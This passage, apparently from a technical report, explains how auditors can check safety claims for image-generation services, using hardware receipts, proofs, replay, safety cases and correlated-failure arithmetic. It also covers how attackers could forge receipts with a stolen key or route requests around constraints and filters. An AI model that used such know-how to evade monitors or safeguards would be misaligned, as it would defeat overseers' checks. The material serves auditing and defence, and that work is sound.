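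An attacker who steals the model's weights harms the provider, but the receipts remain true. A stolen signing key is worse for the auditor, because its holder can sign receipts for images that never passed through an enclave. The provider has a motive to steal the key, and if it owns the servers, it also has unlimited physical access to them. An auditor can reduce the risk by requiring the provider to rent machines in a data centre that the provider can't enter, but then has to trust the data centre's operator.

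Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with new firmware. Because the measurement includes the firmware, customers can reject receipts from a vulnerable version. Receipts signed before anyone knew about the weakness remain doubtful, so an auditor may have to discount months of evidence.

All of this depends on the chip maker, which holds the keys that make a signature credible. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and ran the cloud service. A provider that designs its own chips would be vouching for itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose which signature to trust. But this puts the weights and test data in more places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

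### Comparing proofs, attestation and replay

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation with receipts | Replay of selected requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor trusts | The cryptography, the setup and the translation into equations | The chip maker and the physical security of the machine | The random selection and the completeness of the log |
| What the auditor sees | The proof and the commitments | Signed hashes; the software, if it is public | The weights, the code and the selected prompts |
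| Cost | 19 hours for one step of a tiny picture; no complete run so far | Perhaps 15 percent more time on suitable hardware; 48 times the price in the prototype | Seconds for each selected request, plus storage |
| Requests covered | Those with a proof | Those with a receipt | A sample |
| Most likely failure | The proof leaves out part of the run | Someone extracts a key or changes unmeasured settings | The faulty requests are not in the sample |

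Chan and colleagues propose running every request on trusted hardware and also requiring the provider to produce cryptographic proofs for a random sample of up to 1 percent of requests. A provider that breaks the hardware would still risk failing one of these proofs. Their pseudocode selects fewer requests than their cost formula assumes, because it applies the selection probability once per batch and then selects at most one request from that batch. At a 1 percent rate with batches of 100, each request would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection instead of 1 in 100.

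For diffusion models, this combination would take far too much computing. At 51 days of server time per proof, proving one request in 100 would add an average of half a day of computing for every image the service makes. Proving one in a million would add about four seconds per image, but a service that makes ten million images a day would then check only ten of them. If the constraint were missing from 1 percent of requests, the auditor would have about a 10 percent chance of noticing each day.

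Replay could do the same job as cryptographic proofs with a small fraction of the computation. A provider could give every image a hardware receipt and let the auditor rerun a few thousand random requests. The reruns could reveal receipts forged with a stolen key, because the images would not match the certified sampler's output. The auditor would need access to the weights, but could do the reruns in a second enclave from a different manufacturer without holding a copy. For now, combining receipts with replay is more realistic than using proofs, which are better suited to small programs such as a watermark or a simple safety rule.

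### Valid evidence for a harmful image

None of these methods tests whether the constraint captures the harm. Suppose a harmful picture receives a safe score, as happened in some of Gadginmath and colleagues' runs, and the sampler makes no correction. A proof of that run would be valid, the hardware would sign the receipt, and a replay would match the record. The evidence would correctly support the enforcement and deployment claims even though a customer received a harmful picture.

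An enclave can also run a test for harmful outputs, as Schnabl and colleagues did for toxic language. The enclave's signature shows that the 2.4 percent result came from that model and that test, but not that the classifier recognised toxic answers. People have to check that by reading the answers or, for an image service, by looking at the pictures.

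## Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and to the known reasons for doubt. Its author breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, then attaches the evidence. For an image service, the safety case combines code reviews, labelled pictures, test counts and replayed runs so that an auditor can check for gaps between them.

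### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Many engineers draw them as diagrams, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in the most common notation.

Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives an example in which the claim that a program is correct could rest on test results, a description of how the testers chose the tests, and version records showing that the deployed program is the one they tested. A provider that publishes only its test results has supplied one of these three kinds of evidence.

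Engineers call a recorded reason for doubt a *defeater*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, aim for confidence that no realistic new information would overturn, and they judge a case partly by how well it survives deliberate challenge. Some defeaters stay open, which doesn't invalidate a case but shows readers where it is weak. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an AI safety case. It lists as open the doubt that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and notes that more evidence can't resolve it.

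A safety case that includes no serious doubts can be worse than no safety case. In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when a hot pipe ignited leaking fuel, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the accident as a pure technical failure. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case a year or two earlier. Haddon-Cave told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that the result was a large amount of paperwork in which the aircraft was judged safe and obvious risks were missed.

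Sujan et al. (2016) mention studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common objections to safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible one. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is. An image provider can reduce this bias by paying the auditor to write the list of doubts.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that it can and argues that safeguards prevent it. A provider with a step constraint is making a control case, while one that relies on concept erasure is making an inability case, which is hard to sustain when researchers keep bringing erased concepts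 back.

### A case for an invented service

The service in the sample contract uses the barrier method to avoid realistic nudity. Suppose it also has an output filter. The provider's top claim might be: "In the use the contract describes, the service returns realistic nudity no more often than the contract allows, and the step constraint is the main reason."

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Strongest doubt | What would answer it |
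|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: a picture that satisfies the constraint is not harmful | People's labels on pictures made with the constraint on and off; a search for harmful pictures with a safe score | The score misses a kind of picture that nobody thought to test | A search by a separate team with a different judge; this doubt never closes completely |
| Enforcement: the code keeps every run within the constraint | Code review; recorded runs with the certified 28 steps | The straight-line approximation lets some pictures end outside the safe set | A final check that withholds such pictures, tested with pictures that should fail it |
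| Deployment: the live service runs that code on every request | Hardware-signed receipts; spot checks of random requests | Some requests take a route that produces no receipt | Undercover requests from many accounts and regions; a comparison of receipts with bills |
| Rate: harmful pictures are rarer than the stated limits | A random sample of ordinary use; secret hostile prompts | Attackers learn from their failures, and test prompts don't | Continuous attacks by skilled testers, with the time they needed |

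The rate test measures harmful pictures directly, but it covers only one collection of prompts at one time. The other three claims, on specification, enforcement and deployment, give a reason to expect similar results next month and with untested prompts. The second half of the top claim also depends on them, because an output filter alone could have produced a low rate.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a similar argument for a language model, and much of it carries over to the image service. One of the supporting claims is that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in the live service. The main test result is a curve that relates the hours each tester spent trying to get past the safeguards to the number of harmful requests that succeeded. For the image service, such a curve would help answer the doubt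 about adaptive attackers. A finding that a skilled tester needed 40 hours to get the first harmful picture, for example, would describe the protection against a determined person better than a percentage based on fixed prompts.

The final check needs a safe fallback. GuardPaint, which repairs suspicious pictures, returns the original if no repair is good enough. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system that tries to make the picture safe during generation, then uses a separate detector to examine the latent state. If the detector finds that the attempt failed, the system releases no image. The invented service should do the same, even though customers will get some refusals.

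An auditor should also check whether several claims share the same evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* lists another defeater, which is that two claims rest on the same test method. Suppose the auditor of the image service uses NudeNet both to look for errors in the score and to count harmful pictures in the rate test. Both tests would miss any kind of nudity that NudeNet misses, yet they would appear to confirm each other.

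The doubt about untested kinds of picture remains after all this work. In established safety practice, according to Feakins and colleagues, a *risk owner* decides whether to accept such a risk or spend more on reducing it. The provider should name that person in the safety case.

### How often all the safeguards fail

Call a request a *harmful case* if the model would answer it with a harmful picture when nothing stops it. Suppose that the constraint misses 1 harmful case in 1,000, that the service skips the constraint on 0.1 percent of requests, and that the output filter misses 5 percent of harmful pictures. A harmful picture reaches the filter if the service skips the constraint, or if the constraint runs and misses:

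$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.001 = 0.001999$$

If the filter's failures have nothing to do with the constraint's, the share of harmful cases that reach the customer is

$$0.001999 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. A service with 100 harmful cases a day would return one harmful picture about every 100 days.

Now suppose that the constraint and the filter use the same nudity classifier. The constraint keeps the score below 0.3, while the filter blocks only pictures above 0.6, to avoid annoying customers. This is why the two can have different miss rates. But any harmful picture that the constraint misses has a score below 0.3, so the filter lets it through as well. The filter helps only with the skipped requests:

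$$0.999 \times 0.001 \times 1 \;+\; 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.001049$$

This is about 1 in 950, ten times as many as before, although neither miss rate has changed.

Both results assume that the service skips the constraint at random. At ten million requests a day, 0.1 percent is 10,000 requests, a hundred times the number of harmful cases. If attackers find out which server or account type skips the constraint, they can send all their requests there, leaving only the filter to stop them.

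| Assumption | Harmful cases that reach the customer | At 100 harmful cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 0.010% | One picture in 100 days |
| Constraint and filter share a classifier | 0.105% | One picture in 10 days |
| Attackers always use the unprotected route | 5% | Five pictures a day |

The sample contract allows 2 percent of hostile prompts (1 in 50) to succeed. If every hostile prompt is a harmful case, the service stays well within this limit in the first two rows and exceeds it in the last. For this provider, closing the unprotected route matters more than improving the classifier.

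Making the shared filter as strict as the constraint would reduce the last row from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, but the middle row only from 0.105 to 0.100 percent, because nearly all of the pictures counted there already score below 0.3. A different filter that misses 10 percent of harmful pictures, but not the same ones as the constraint, would bring the middle row down to 0.02 percent. That is about a fifth of its current value, even though this filter alone misses twice as many harmful pictures as the shared one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about AI safety research in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always failed together.

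### Measuring shared failures

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives an exact formula for two safeguards with miss rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + \rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. For the invented service, with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.002$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.0097 and the product is 0.0001. A correlation of 0.1, usually considered weak, therefore makes the probability that both miss about ten times higher than if they were independent. The shared classifier gives roughly this correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, the filter catches almost nothing that gets past the constraint.

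OpenAI has published enough figures to calculate such a correlation for a real service. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated pictures from hostile prompts, and an automatic grader judged 685 of them to break the rules. The check on the finished picture missed 87, and the check on the prompt missed 156. If these misses were independent, about 20 pictures would have passed both checks. In fact 27 did, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.075. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. In the product's thinking mode, which plans the picture before drawing it, 58 of 464 passed both checks, close to the 56 expected if the misses were independent.

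With OpenAI's fairly high miss rates, that correlation raised the combined failure rate only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent, but with the invented service's much lower miss rates, it would multiply the combined failure rate by about eight. So dependence matters most for providers that claim very low miss rates.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why separately developed safeguards still tend to fail together. Some cases are harder than others, so when one safeguard fails, the case is probably hard and the other is more likely to fail too. A dark, partly covered figure in an unusual style might be hard for any nudity detector. Safeguards with a common origin are even more likely to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, cites evidence that different models'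 errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. Two filters from different companies may be fine-tuned from the same base model, so the auditor should ask where each came from.

The auditor can also test for shared failures. If the two safeguards fail independently, they should both miss the same harmful picture about once in 20,000. Proving that the rate is no higher takes about 60,000 harmful pictures without a joint miss. A much easier test is to collect 30 harmful pictures that the constraint's score wrongly accepts and run the filter on them. An independent filter should catch 28 or 29, while the filter in the shared-classifier example would catch none.

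A breakdown can also disable both safeguards at once. Eslamimehr shows that if this happens in a share $\gamma$ of cases, the combined failure rate can be as high as

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$$

If a faulty update switches off the constraint and the filter for one hour in a 30-day month, $\gamma$ is 0.14 percent and the result is 0.15 percent, 15 times the figure that assumes independence. A third or fourth filter wouldn't help if the same update disabled it.

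Littlewood and Rushby also identify a case in which multiplying is legitimate, where one safeguard is so simple that it may contain no faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has a complex protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. If the simple system has no faults, it never fails, and if it has one, at worst it fails every time the complex system does. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the complex system's failure rate times the probability that the simple one has a fault.

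In the image service, the final check only compares a score with a limit, so it could be free of faults. If the sampler leaves 1 picture in 1,000 outside the safe set, and the auditor puts the probability of a fault in the check at 1 in 100, the estimated chance that the service releases a given picture with an unacceptable score is at most 1 in 100,000. This argument supports the enforcement claim but not the specification claim, because a nudity classifier can't plausibly be free of faults.

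### How much evidence each claim needs

Providers can phrase a safety claim in ways that sound similar but need very different evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested for it" | Dated results, including failures; the version, the judge, and the source and number of prompts | How often the service fails in normal use |
| "Harmful images are below a stated rate" | A random sample of the stated use, large enough for the zero-failure bound or its equivalent with failures; a judge with a known miss rate; evidence that the service still runs the tested version | Other kinds of use, and why the rate is low |
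| "The constraint ran on every request" | A review of the sampler code; a hardware receipt or a cryptographic proof for every image; a check that no requests are missing | Whether the constraint captures the harm |
| "No harmful sample is possible" | A definition of harm that a program can compute exactly; a verified final check that withholds every output that fails it; a receipt or proof that the check ran on every output | Harm outside the definition; attacks on the hardware |

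Spot checks alone don't support "every request", because a random sample can miss a small share of skipped requests.

A provider can support the claim that no harmful sample is possible only when the harm is an exact property of the output. The claim could cover a picture whose brightness must stay below a limit, a text that must not contain any word from a fixed list, or a robot plan whose waypoints must lie outside a circle. In each case, the final check is enough to support the claim, whatever happened during sampling. A proof about the sampler can replace the check only if the code satisfies the proof's condition exactly, as it can for the brightness limit, apart from rounding.

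The provider cannot make this claim for nudity, violence or pictures of real people, because any program that recognises them makes mistakes. It could truthfully claim that no picture with a nudity score above 0.3 can leave the service, but customers would probably take this to mean that no nude picture can. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a mathematical guarantee of AI safety can hold even when its formal definition of safety is too narrow to exclude a catastrophe.

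### What OpenAI publishes

A *system card* is a developer's description of a product's risks, safeguards and tests. OpenAI's cards for its two latest image products are fairly detailed, so they are a useful comparison.

| | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards named | Prompt classifiers; a monitor that checks uploaded and finished pictures | Filtered training data; prompt checks by a language model; a monitor as in 2.0; a joint check of prompt and uploaded picture |
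| Test | 3,112 hostile prompts, repeated for thinking mode | A fixed set of hostile prompts, number not stated |
| Harmful images that would have reached the user | 0.87%; 0.84% in thinking mode | 1.09%; 1.41% for the Flare model |
| Judge | Automatic grader, consensus of ten judgements | Automatic labels |
| Outside check | A bioweapons expert examined some images; no outside audit mentioned | None mentioned |
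| Sampling process | Not described | Not described |

The figures in this table come from different tests, so the new product's higher failure rate doesn't mean it is worse than the old one. OpenAI ran Images 2.0 again in the September test, and its failure rate was 1.64 percent, almost twice the April figure. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in the card, but the most likely reason is a different set of prompts. Such a percentage therefore means little apart from its test. OpenAI also reports no statistically significant differences in harmful images between Images 2.0 and 2.5.

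The September percentages also give a rough idea of how small some of the tests were. For extremism, all the figures fit a test with 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. If there were 39, the reported failure rate of 0.00 percent would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4 percent on such prompts. For sexual content, the figures fit a test with 193 prompts, of which four produced a visible harmful image with Images 2.0 and one did with the main 2.5 model.

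The grader adds further doubt, because a harmful picture that it and the monitor both miss counts as safe. OpenAI doesn't say in either card whether the monitor and grader share a base model, or how often people agree with the grader. In the September card, OpenAI also stopped reporting separate figures for each layer, so readers can no longer calculate how correlated the layers' failures are.

The cards support only the claim "we tested for it." OpenAI largely acknowledges this, stating that the figures don't represent ordinary traffic and that the September results apply only to the fixed test set and the configurations it tested. It makes no claim about a step constraint, so it has no duty to prove one. A provider that advertised one would need to publish much more, starting with the steps at which the constraint acts and the share of live requests with a valid receipt.

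OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic or systemic risks from its most advanced models, so nudity, hateful pictures and most of the other harms in these tests probably fall outside it.

### Keeping the claim true after launch

A safety case describes a service at one point in time. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for focusing their safety cases on the decision to release a system, whereas engineers in older industries start the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. The case for an image service should therefore cover what the provider did before release, such as filtering the training data, and what it will do afterwards.

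Eslamimehr proposes a signed release document, with an expiry date, that ties together the model, its settings, the test results and any unresolved findings. Any material change cancels permission to run the model until independent reviewers sign a new document. The sample contract is more lenient about additions to the prompt filter.

**Monitoring.** The output filter can serve as an alarm for the constraint. With 100 harmful cases a day, a working constraint lets about one harmful picture through to the filter every five days. If the constraint fails completely, the filter receives all 100 each day and blocks 95. This increase may not be noticeable in the total number of blocks if the filter also raises 10,000 false alarms a day. But if people review 1,000 randomly chosen blocked pictures, they should find about nine harmful ones after such a failure and almost always none before it. This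 review can't detect harmful pictures that both the constraint and the filter miss, so the provider also needs user reports and continued attacks by its own testers.

Clymer and colleagues require the developer to keep testing after release and to act before the estimated risk crosses the agreed threshold, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access. They use one month as a placeholder for the developer's response time. A month may be too long for an image service, because a prompt that bypasses the safeguards can spread through a forum in a day.

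When a harmful picture turns up, the provider should find out which supporting claim failed and tell the auditor and the customers who rely on it.

| What the investigation finds | Claim that failed | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt, acceptable score | Specification | Block similar pictures with a separate filter, then retest the score |
| Valid receipt, unacceptable score | Enforcement | Stop returning pictures until the final check works |
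| The service made the picture without a valid receipt | Deployment | Close that route and look for other pictures that came through it |
| More harmful pictures than the stated limit allows | Rate | Withdraw the stated rate and run a new test |

One harmful picture with an acceptable score disproves the claim that no harmful sample is possible, and the provider should withdraw that claim the same day. It doesn't disprove a claim that fewer than 1 picture in 1,000 is harmful, but it is a reason to look for more harmful pictures. If the provider finds an unprotected route, it should suspend its claim that the constraint ran on every request. The suspension should cover the whole period in which the route was open, including the time before the discovery.

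A provider that withdraws a safety claim sometimes has to close the service too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, involving a model for long-running tasks that the company was using internally. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and only then restored limited access. An image provider that finds harmful pictures with safe scores could follow the same sequence, with the auditor rather than the provider deciding when to reinstate the claim.
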